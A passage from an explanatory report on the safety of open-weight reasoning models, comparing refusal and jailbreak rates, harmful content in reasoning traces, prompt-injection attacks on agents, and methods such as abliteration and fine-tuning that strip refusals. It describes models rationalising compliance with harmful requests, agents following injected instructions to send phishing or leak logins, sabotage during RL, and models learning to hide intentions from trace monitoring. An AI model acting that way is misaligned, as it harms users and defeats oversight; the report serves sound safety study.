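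V3 is a better comparison for R1, because DeepSeek built both models on the same base and tested both without a filter. Two of the four groups of questions account for about 81 of R1's 85 extra unsafe answers. On illegal and criminal behaviour, R1's unsafe rate was 28.9% and V3's was 17.3%. On harmful behaviour, which includes self-harm, manipulation and privacy violations, the rates were 32.5% and 17.5%. The rates were nearly equal on discrimination, and R1's was about four percentage points higher on ethics.

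DeepSeek writes that R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour exceptionally well. This claim is consistent with the results when the filter is on, but hard to reconcile with the unsafe rate of 28.9% when it is off.

Jailbreaks doubled V3's unsafe rate and more than tripled R1's. R1 was the only model that refused less often when the questions included a jailbreak.

DeepSeek then translated the questions into 50 languages and scored the responses, with 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. Without the filter, R1 scored 74.2% and V3 scored 75.3%. R1's scores ranged from 66.8% in Vietnamese to 84.1% in Urdu, and DeepSeek concludes that the model has no obvious weak language. However, refusals earn so many points that a model that refused every question would score 80%, more than R1 did overall.

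Under the same scoring, the original Chinese and English results come to about 74% for R1 and 81% for V3. So R1 was about as safe in other languages as in Chinese and English, while V3 lost most of its advantage over R1.

### Harmful content in the trace

R1 can write something harmful in its reasoning trace and then leave it out of the answer. DeepSeek measured this with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Without a filter, 58.0% of R1's responses were safe when DeepSeek hid the trace, but only 35.0% were safe when the trace counted as part of the response. For V3, which writes no separate trace, 67.0% of responses were safe. The 35.0% figure is the relevant one for downloaded copies of R1 because their users see the trace.

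Including the trace made much less difference on the other five public benchmarks in DeepSeek's report. It changed R1's score by at most 1.1 points on each, and the score rose on two.

DeepSeek attributes R1's weak HarmBench result largely to questions about intellectual property. For example, R1 does not refuse a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", and HarmBench counts this as unsafe. Reproducing song lyrics is a much less serious failure than helping with a weapon.

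However, copyright requests can't account for all of R1's failures if DeepSeek used HarmBench's standard text set, which has 400 requests, 100 of them about copyright. Even if R1 failed all 100, it must also have failed at least 68 of the other 300 with the reasoning trace hidden, and at least 160 with the trace included.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the safety of reasoning traces and answers separately. The table gives the percentage of each that GPT-4o rated safe, for R1 and for the 70-billion-parameter model distilled from it.

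| Test | R1, answer | R1, trace | 70B student, answer | 70B student, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (laws and company policies) | 51.6 | 48.5 | 46.0 | 40.4 |
| MITRE (help with cyberattacks) | 7.4 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 49.6 | 38.9 | 43.2 | 35.0 |
| WildGuard (jailbreaks) | 33.2 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 15.3 |

The traces were less safe than the answers in every case, with the largest gap under jailbreaks. Zhou and colleagues read the responses and found two common patterns. In the more serious one, the model generates harmful content in its trace and only then flags the problem. For example, when asked how to break into the United Nations' networks, a model listed several general approaches in its trace, noted that this was illegal, and declined in its answer. In the other pattern, the model flags the risk early and looks for a legitimate version of the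 request. Its trace may mention related information, but this usually gives the user little direct help.

A developer that trains only the final answer to be safe can therefore leave material in the trace that helps with a harmful request. DeepSeek's safety reward also covered R1's traces, but these results suggest that DeepSeek trained with it too briefly to make the traces as safe as the answers.

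### Independent tests of R1

Zhou and colleagues also compared R1 with V3 and with OpenAI's o3-mini, a closed reasoning model. The figures are again percentages of safe answers.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 38.8 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| MITRE | 14.6 | 7.4 | 80.9 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 82.2 | 49.6 | 95.4 |
| Spear phishing over several messages | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

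R1 was safer than V3 on AIR-Bench, which covers a wide range of subjects, but less safe on two of the three cybersecurity tests. R1 fell furthest behind on code-interpreter requests involving social engineering (deceiving people into giving up information or access), where its safety rate was more than 50 points below V3's. R1 had also been less safe than V3 overall in DeepSeek's tests, so which model looks safer depends on the questions asked.

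R1 was also better at the harmful tasks it agreed to do. In the phishing test, it averaged 2.89 out of 5 for manipulation skills, compared with 2.17 for V3. On AIR-Bench questions that both models answered unsafely, two reward models rated R1's answers as more helpful. The rate of unsafe answers doesn't measure this difference, because a vague answer and a detailed plan count equally.

Zhou and colleagues report that the WildGuard jailbreaks succeeded 73.9% of the time against R1 and 84.6% against V3, whereas DeepSeek found V3 much more robust. The two studies' figures for R1 differ by only 12 points, so most of the disagreement is about V3. V3 resisted many of DeepSeek's jailbreak templates but few of the WildGuard prompts, which suggests that its robustness depended on the kind of jailbreak. The WildGuard jailbreaks also succeeded 56.6% of the time against the closed o3-mini.

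In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and the later DeepSeek-V3.1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, yet it answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

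TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's own service, so the tests measured what the weights do by themselves. TechRepublic gives compliance rates of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the US models, slightly different figures that may refer to particular kinds of request.

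The US models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Opus 4 and gpt-oss. The first three are closed, so their providers' filters may have contributed to the low rate. But if the 5 to 12% range includes gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model, then refusal training alone can make a downloadable model resist these jailbreaks.

The announcement is also openly political. It quotes the US commerce secretary saying that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This is a reason to read its conclusions with care, but anyone can download the same weights and check the jailbreak result. The other two studies also found that R1 fails against most jailbreaks, and the failure rates across all three are 74%, 86% and 94%.

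Harmful requests can also reach a model through material it is working on, such as an email containing hidden instructions. Zhou and colleagues found that such attacks, called prompt injection, succeeded 40.2% of the time against R1, 34.3% against V3 and 15.5% against o3-mini. In CAISI's simulated tests, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow such malicious instructions. Some agents sent phishing emails or passed on a user's login details. Weak safeguards therefore also endanger honest users, since the victim in these cases is the person running the model.

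### Open models of 2026

The most detailed government test of a newer open model is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers without a filter, but tested US models with their filters on, as the public uses them.

GLM-5.2 resisted direct requests for help with cyberattacks much better than R1 had. CAISI wrote 30 such requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker could learn less even from one that worked. CAISI used different requests to test DeepSeek, so the comparison is not exact. The GLM-5.2 results still show that a model can withstand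 many common jailbreaks without a filter.

GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench. In these tasks, the model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and has up to 300 turns to try to write a program that exploits it. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with offensive cyber work when the user doesn't state a malicious purpose.

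Whether GLM-5.2 should have refused these tasks is debatable, since defenders also write exploits to test their systems. A model that refused all such work would have been less useful to Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its servers in July. But an attacker can leave out the motive, and the model cannot check who is asking.

On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often than the US models and gave more detail, but it complied less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the information was correct, so its results reflect the model's willingness to help more than the danger of its answers. CAISI also treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse, because people can modify the weights to remove refusals.

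GLM-5.2 also did well against hidden instructions. None of the 31 public attacks in CAISI's test took control of it. CAISI's automated system also developed attacks for each model. These needed more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open models, but fewer than against closed US models.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) collects May 2026 scores for several more models. HarmBench and AIR-Bench scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The last column covers hazardous virology questions that experts think a model should refuse. Lower is better in that column, so the score is presumably the percentage of questions the model did not refuse.

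| Model | Weights | HarmBench | AIR-Bench | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 0.99 | 0.93 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed | 0.99 | 0.86 | 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 0.94 | 0.86 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.87 | 0.77 | 99.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 0.80 | 0.94 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 0.68 | 0.78 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open | 0.47 | 0.40 | 100.0 |

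The open models have the three lowest HarmBench scores, but they differ greatly from one another, so openness alone does not determine how readily a model refuses. One of them, GLM-5.1, has the highest AIR-Bench score in the table, just above GPT-5.5. The closed models' scores may again include the effect of filters.

GLM-5.1's results also show why a high average score can be misleading. AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, from privacy violations and defamation to help with cyberattacks. A model can refuse most of the benchmark's requests and still answer nearly every virology question that experts consider hazardous. Several closed models have the same weakness. Of the models in the table, only Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than half of the virology questions.

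The table leaves out the index's overall score for the Stanford tests, which include HarmBench. That score also draws on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, on which Mistral Large 3 scored 0.14. Random guessing among BBQ's three options would give about 0.33, so the model probably answered in a format that the scoring program did not recognise.

### Why reasoning training changes refusals

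In an ordinary chat model, the first few words of the answer largely settle whether it refuses. A reasoning model writes its trace first, and this text can change the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much in the resampling experiment described in the previous section. They gave every answer a compliance score from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (full and specific help) and compared two averages:

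$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(s_i)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\sigma(s_{ij})]$$

Here $s_i$ is the set of scores for all answers to prompt $i$, $s_{ij}$ is the set for answers that follow trace $j$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every answer scores 0 after one and 1 after the other. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each trace, so all the variation comes from the trace. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the average standard deviation within a trace was only 0.003, so the trace almost completely determined the score.

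In the Llama 8B model distilled from R1, the first sentence of the trace could determine whether the model complied, as with the identity-theft request in the previous section. But there is no simple rule for which wording leads to a refusal. In two different openings, the model took up the identity-theft request as its own. The average compliance score was 0.98 after one and only 0.18 after the other, which was worded more like the original prompt.

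Refusals that vary from one reasoning trace to another are weak protection against someone who can ask repeatedly. If a model complies with a request in 30% of attempts, the chance of at least one compliant answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The operator of a hosted service may notice the repeated requests and close the account, but nobody else sees requests made to a model on a private machine. A test that samples one answer per question therefore understates what a persistent user can obtain.

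A model's reasoning trace can also lead it to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), Yong and Bach found this behaviour in several open reasoning models, including some distilled from R1, after training on harmless maths or code. For example, when asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, a model might assume, with no basis in the prompt, that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. The models often identified a request as harmful and then generated a reason to comply. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training data largely prevented this.

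Zhou and colleagues found related failures when they tested R1 with jailbreaks. In some traces, the model identified a safety concern but continued with the task. In others, it treated the request as acceptable because of the jailbreak's cover story, or did not address safety at all. The trace could also help, since some models identified a disguised danger in it and then gave a relatively safe answer.

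Comparing a reasoning model with a chat model can't separate the effect of writing a reasoning trace from the effect of different training. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) avoided this problem by testing Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a trace. On AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, its safety score for questions about deception was 0.90 without a trace and 0.71 with one. The weights were the same in both cases, so reasoning before the answer must have caused the drop. The scores came from a reward model, and they may differ from a person's judgment of harm.

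Jia and colleagues found a much larger gap between the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 0.35 and 0.91 on deception, respectively. But the distilled model began as a base model, so much of the gap may come from safety training it never received.

A long trace does not always weaken refusals. How a developer trains the reasoning seems to affect them more than whether the model reasons at all. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about a written safety policy in its trace, and the model refused a large share of the prompts in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study. When they asked it for help setting up a drug laboratory, the model identified the request as disallowed in its trace and refused.

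There is also evidence that RL on maths and code need not damage refusals. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that RL with verifiable rewards improved models' reasoning while leaving their safety intact or better on several adversarial benchmarks. The paper's theoretical argument relies on the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $r$ the reward, the best possible model under such a penalty is

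$$\pi^*(o \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(o \mid q)\, e^{r(q,o)/\beta}}{Z(q)}$$

where $\pi_{ref}$ is the starting model and $Z(q)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If refusing and complying earn the same reward on a harmful prompt, the exponential term is the same for both, and the model refuses exactly as often as before.

This reasoning applies only partly to real training. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that improves its algebra can also change how it responds to a harmful request. The protection would also have been weak for R1, because DeepSeek used a small penalty and kept updating the reference model. Most importantly, R1-Zero began as a base model, which had no refusals for the penalty to preserve.

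The result helps explain why so much of the evidence for weakened refusals comes from distilled models. A model well trained to refuse may lose less of that training through RL, which trains it on its own answers, than through imitating another model's traces. A proper test would be to train the same chat model both ways on the same problems and compare its refusals afterwards.

In their 2026 study of sabotage during RL on programming problems, Zhang and colleagues also found fewer harmful actions from reasoning models. They tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off, and varied how strongly the system prompt pointed towards sabotage. They then repeated the tests with the same text in a file the model could find while working as an agent. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the model wrote harmful code at least once.

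| What the text contained | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, text in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions | 70.3 | 20.8 | 96.7 |
| Hints | 33.3 | 5.8 | 66.7 |
| Background information only | 21.7 | 5.8 | 69.2 |

Reasoning appears to make the model much safer in the first two columns, the opposite of what Jia and colleagues found for the same model on AttaQ. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reasoning models ignored the system prompt, because their outputs concentrated on the programming problem. The last column supports this explanation, since the model wrote harmful code in at least two-thirds of the scenarios when it came across the same information while working. The low scores in the middle column therefore suggest inattention more than caution. The researchers could not run the agent test with non-reasoning models, because those models could not complete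 the task reliably, so it is unclear whether reasoning made the agents more or less dangerous.

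## What happens to safety when the weights are modified

The refusal rates in the previous section are for models as their developers released them. Anyone who downloads the weights can train them further or edit them directly, and either change can remove nearly all of a model's refusals while leaving its knowledge and reasoning almost intact. Some people do this deliberately, while others weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose.

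### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model learns most of what it knows in pre-training. Refusal training mainly changes how it responds to dangerous questions, not what it knows about the subject, so a person who removes the refusal behaviour does not have to teach the model any chemistry or hacking.

Studies of models' internals also support this. As an earlier section described, researchers can find a direction in a model's activations that controls how often it backtracks. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request.

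People remove refusals in two main ways. They train the model further to comply with harmful requests, or they edit the weights so that the refusal direction no longer has any effect. The second method, which requires no training, is known as "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration" (CTC Sentinel, 2026).

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at most make this burdensome. The section on built-in safeguards explains how developers can try to make their models harder to modify.

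### The spread of models without refusals

*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News, says that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures count listings, and one original model can have many edited versions, so the increase does not show how many people use them. The developers of the original models can't tell how many people use the edited versions either.

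Removing refusals used to take time and expertise. Automated tools can now do it in a few minutes, and Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a $400 laptop is enough. That can only be true of small models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint document from Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, argues that the largest open models need so much computing power and skill that mainly well-resourced groups can misuse them.

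This barrier may be lower than it sounds. *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-drafted newsletter, describes a safety evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in which one tester cut refusals from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. This second-hand account needs checking against the study itself. Tse and colleagues also point out that a modified model can spread like any other file, so one person's work can serve many users. Those users still need hardware that can run the model.

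People want these models for different reasons. WXXI News mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks, but also a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one of the automated tools, objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable and argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He does not dispute that the tools remove safeguards.

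### Measuring the safety gap

The safety gap is the difference between what a model will do for a malicious user before and after someone removes its safeguards. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) built software to measure this gap and tested models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families.

They measured knowledge and willingness separately. For knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but test knowledge related to hazardous information. The software takes whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, so it gets an answer even if the model would otherwise refuse.

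The team measured willingness with 1,111 openly harmful requests that DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A language model judged whether each response complied.

The product of the two scores is the model's "effective dangerous capability", and the gap is the change in that product:

$$\text{gap} = a_{\text{after}}\, c_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}\, c_{\text{before}}$$

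Here $a$ is the share of WMDP questions the model answers correctly and $c$ is the share of harmful requests it complies with. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answered 73% of the biology questions correctly both before and after the team removed its safeguards. Its compliance rose from 0% to 73%, so its gap is 0.73 × 0.73 − 0.73 × 0 = 0.53.

The table gives biology results for models that the team fine-tuned on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The gaps are calculated from the rounded scores in the other columns.

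| Model | Knowledge before (%) | Knowledge after (%) | Compliance before (%) | Compliance after (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57 | 57 | 2 | 58 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66 | 67 | 3 | 70 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73 | 73 | 0 | 73 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82 | 82 | 18 | 78 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85 | 85 | 3 | 80 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51 | 45 | 74 | 51 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67 | 67 | 75 | 79 | 0.03 |
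| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 75 | 43 | 98 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81 | 82 | 20 | 95 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84 | 84 | 21 | 92 | 0.60 |

Compliance usually rose sharply, while knowledge barely changed except in the smallest Qwen model. This is the clearest evidence that refusal training hides dangerous knowledge without removing it.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. In the Llama family, larger models had more knowledge and also complied more often after the fine-tuning. The gap dips at 70 billion parameters only because that model already complied with 18% of requests as released. In the Qwen family, much of the increase arises because the two smallest models complied with about three-quarters of requests before modification, so they had few safeguards to lose. A small gap is therefore not necessarily a good sign, and the level of dangerous capability after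 modification matters more to someone assessing a release.

The method of removal also mattered. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples lowered the quality of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to ordinary trivia questions from 93% to 70%, while direct editing left it at 92% and raised biology compliance to 98%. Fine-tuning reduced quality less in large models, by five points for the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

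The combined score is only a rough measure of danger. A model that knows nothing would score about 0.25 if it complied with everything, because guessing gets about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right. Multiplying the two scores also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on the harmless ones, which the team acknowledges may overstate the risk. The tests covered only two families of ordinary chat models, not reasoning models, and none had defences designed to survive modification.

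### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that earlier developers had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what a determined attacker could do with it.

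They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good RL infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the RL software that OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models.

In one experiment, researchers used RL to reward an OpenAI reasoning model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA held up. So removing refusals from a reasoning model need not damage its reasoning, even if the developer trained it to reason about a safety policy, as OpenAI had done with this model.

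After removing the model's refusals, the team tried to increase its abilities in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from dangerous in that area.

#### Biology

For biology, the researchers combined the training against refusals with training on public and internal biology questions and on using a web browser while reasoning. In early tests, the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they added examples of that task.

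They compared the result with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that had no refusals. They also tested three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The expert scores in the table come from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score (%) | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
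|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on creating biological threats | about 20 | Above | Below | Level with all three |
| Tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to find in print) | 80 | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54 | Below | Below | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4 | Below | Below | Above all three |

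On the first test, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, so most of the improvement there came from removing refusals. For the last test, which was new, scientists with PhDs wrote 52 protocols they had used, with details that do not appear online, and then introduced realistic mistakes. No model reached the 80th percentile of the 12 experts who took the test. On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI reports in the model card that o3 came first, but Wallace and colleagues had tested a near-final version of gpt-oss.

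The biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

These comparisons favour gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models for biology. A fairer comparison uses the released version of each model, with gpt-oss running without a browser. On most tests in that comparison, at least one other open model scored about as high as gpt-oss. OpenAI had at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the study, and their scores weakened the case that gpt-oss would add something new.

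#### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a participant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The model could use a command line and a browser, but the team blocked websites containing solutions.

After the training, scores on professional-level challenges were only slightly higher, by less than the margin of error, and still about three points below o3's. In five simulated networks, where the model had to carry out a complete attack, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

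Wallace and colleagues offer several explanations. The released model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser also contributed little, since the model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, and the model had already received extensive training on those.

An attacker can also simply try again, but a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The team therefore fitted a curve for pass@k that rises more slowly than it would if attempts were independent:

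$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success in one attempt, and the exponent $\alpha$ measures how much each new attempt adds. If $p$ = 0.1, reaching a 75% chance of success would take about 13 attempts if they are independent ($\alpha$ = 1) and about 173 if $\alpha$ = 0.5. The team estimated 367 attempts for gpt-oss on the professional challenges. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own machine, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

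#### The decision to release

OpenAI mainly assessed whether the modified gpt-oss reached the "High" level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the modified gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

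Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss to be small. They thought it might add slightly to what open models could do in biology, but did not think it would significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### What a worst-case test cannot show

The weights of gpt-oss will stay the same, but attackers' tools and training methods will improve, so future attackers could exceed the scores OpenAI measured in August 2025. OpenAI describes those scores as probable lower bounds. The test ran the model in simple software, and Wallace and colleagues note that more elaborate setups, in which an agent delegates work to other agents, have performed better in other research. Their training data was also small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

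Future attackers could also fine-tune a released model on solutions from a stronger one. OpenAI briefly tried this with gpt-oss, using successful solutions from a predecessor of o3, and saw no improvement in cybersecurity. But that predecessor was only a little stronger than gpt-oss, and much stronger models have appeared since. As an earlier section showed, a small number of solutions from a stronger model can sometimes extend what RL achieves.

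METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed an early draft and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. One of METR's most urgent requests was for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them or explain why it chose them. Readers can therefore check that modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the High threshold.

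METR's review was also narrow in scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the review, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

METR also notes that OpenAI's testing did not cover actors with more resources than the attacker it imagined. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up intends no harm, but anyone who downloads those weights starts from a more capable model than the one OpenAI tested.

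Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with comparing each release only with existing models. A series of releases could each add very little but together reach a dangerous level. Open models such as Kimi K2.6 are already much more capable than gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's result does not extend to them, and each would need its own test. The section on release decisions covers a fine-tuning study that the American company Thinking Machines ran on its model Inkling.

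### Losing safeguards by accident

Dombrowski and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmless data, to imitate a business that adapts a model for its own use. They took examples from a public dataset and kept only those with safe responses, many of which were explicit refusals of harmful requests.

Even so, the models complied much more often with dangerous requests. Fine-tuning on just 50 harmless examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance on biological weapons from 0% to 74%. With 1,000 examples, it reached 86%, higher than after the fine-tuning on harmful examples. The 405-billion-parameter Llama went from 3% to 60% with 50 examples and 77% with 1,000. Qwen2.5-72B went from 21% to 97% with 50 and 94% with 1,000. The smallest Llama's compliance stayed lower, at 34% with 50 and 26% with 1,000.

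The size of the effect probably depends on the training settings. The toolkit searches for effective settings automatically, because small differences can determine whether safeguards survive. A business using gentler settings might weaken the safeguards less, but it would have no reason to notice the loss, because the model would still perform well at its intended task. Anyone who fine-tunes an open model therefore needs to repeat the safety tests afterwards, since the developer's published refusal rates may no longer apply.

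Training a model to reason better can also make it less safe. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) tested models fine-tuned on maths, logic puzzles and multi-step common-sense questions. The rate of misaligned responses generally rose on HarmBench and on AgentHarm, which tests agents on harmful tasks. This agrees with the evidence on distillation, in which student models often became less cautious after learning from correct and harmless solutions.

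Tse and colleagues warn that many applications depend on a few open base models, so a flaw in one of them can spread widely. A company that offers its fine-tuned model to the public may be giving malicious users a model whose refusals it removed unintentionally.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

A model without refusals does harmful things when asked. Some fine-tuned models also behave badly without being asked, which is more dangerous for ordinary users. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it broadly misaligned, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

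In the usual example of emergent misalignment, a developer fine-tunes a model on programs that contain security holes, and the model then gives harmful responses on subjects unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined models' internals and concluded that the narrow training wears away the structures that earlier safety training had built. On this account, emergent misalignment is closely related to the accidental loss of refusals, because in both cases fine-tuning on something else damages the earlier safety training.

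If a company trains a model on its own old code, and much of that code is insecure, the model could pick up more than bad programming habits. Testing only its programming would miss the other changes, which the model could also pass on to student models through subliminal learning.

Users may be able to spot the problem in a reasoning model's trace, but how much the trace reveals depends partly on training. OpenAI found in earlier research that a model penalised during training for "bad thoughts" in its trace can learn to hide its intentions and misbehave anyway. OpenAI therefore chose not to train the traces of gpt-oss directly, and warns that they may contain material that breaks its safety policies.

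Anyone who has the weights can reverse a developer's choice not to train the wording of reasoning traces. A business that shows the traces to customers might train them to look polite and harmless, which would make them less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Rewarding misbehaviour can also leave traces uninformative even when the training does not target their wording, as in Yanda Chen and colleagues' experiments with hints. A trace that shows no misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that a modified model is safe, particularly if its publisher does not explain how it was trained.

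## What harm open reasoning models make possible

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already pose. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, publishing another adds little risk, even if both are dangerous. The first open model to reach a new level of ability adds more, because it gives that ability to people a closed service might have turned away.

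### The marginal-risk argument

How much a release adds depends on how far the model can help someone do harm, what that person could already get from closed models and earlier open ones, and how much the same release helps defenders. A simple formula shows how these combine. Suppose attackers make $n$ attempts a year, each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each success does damage $L$ on average, so that the expected harm is $npL$. A release then multiplies the number of attempts by $a$ and their chance of success by $b$, while better defences stop a share $d$ of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The expected harm changes by

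$$\Delta H = npL\,\big[ab(1-d) - 1\big]$$

If attempts increase by half ($a = 1.5$) and each becomes 20% more likely to succeed ($b = 1.2$), then $ab = 1.8$ and harm rises by 80% unless defences improve. Defenders would have to stop 44% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed to cancel the increase. If attackers already have an equally good model, $a$ and $b$ are both close to 1, and even a small gain for defenders makes the release beneficial.

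Measuring these quantities directly would require knowing who uses an open model and for what. Most of the available evidence shows what models can do in tests, which only partly determines $b$.

### The cyber lag

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

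AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as breaking weak encryption or working out how a program functions without its source code. The easiest need some technical background, and the hardest usually need more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts per task.

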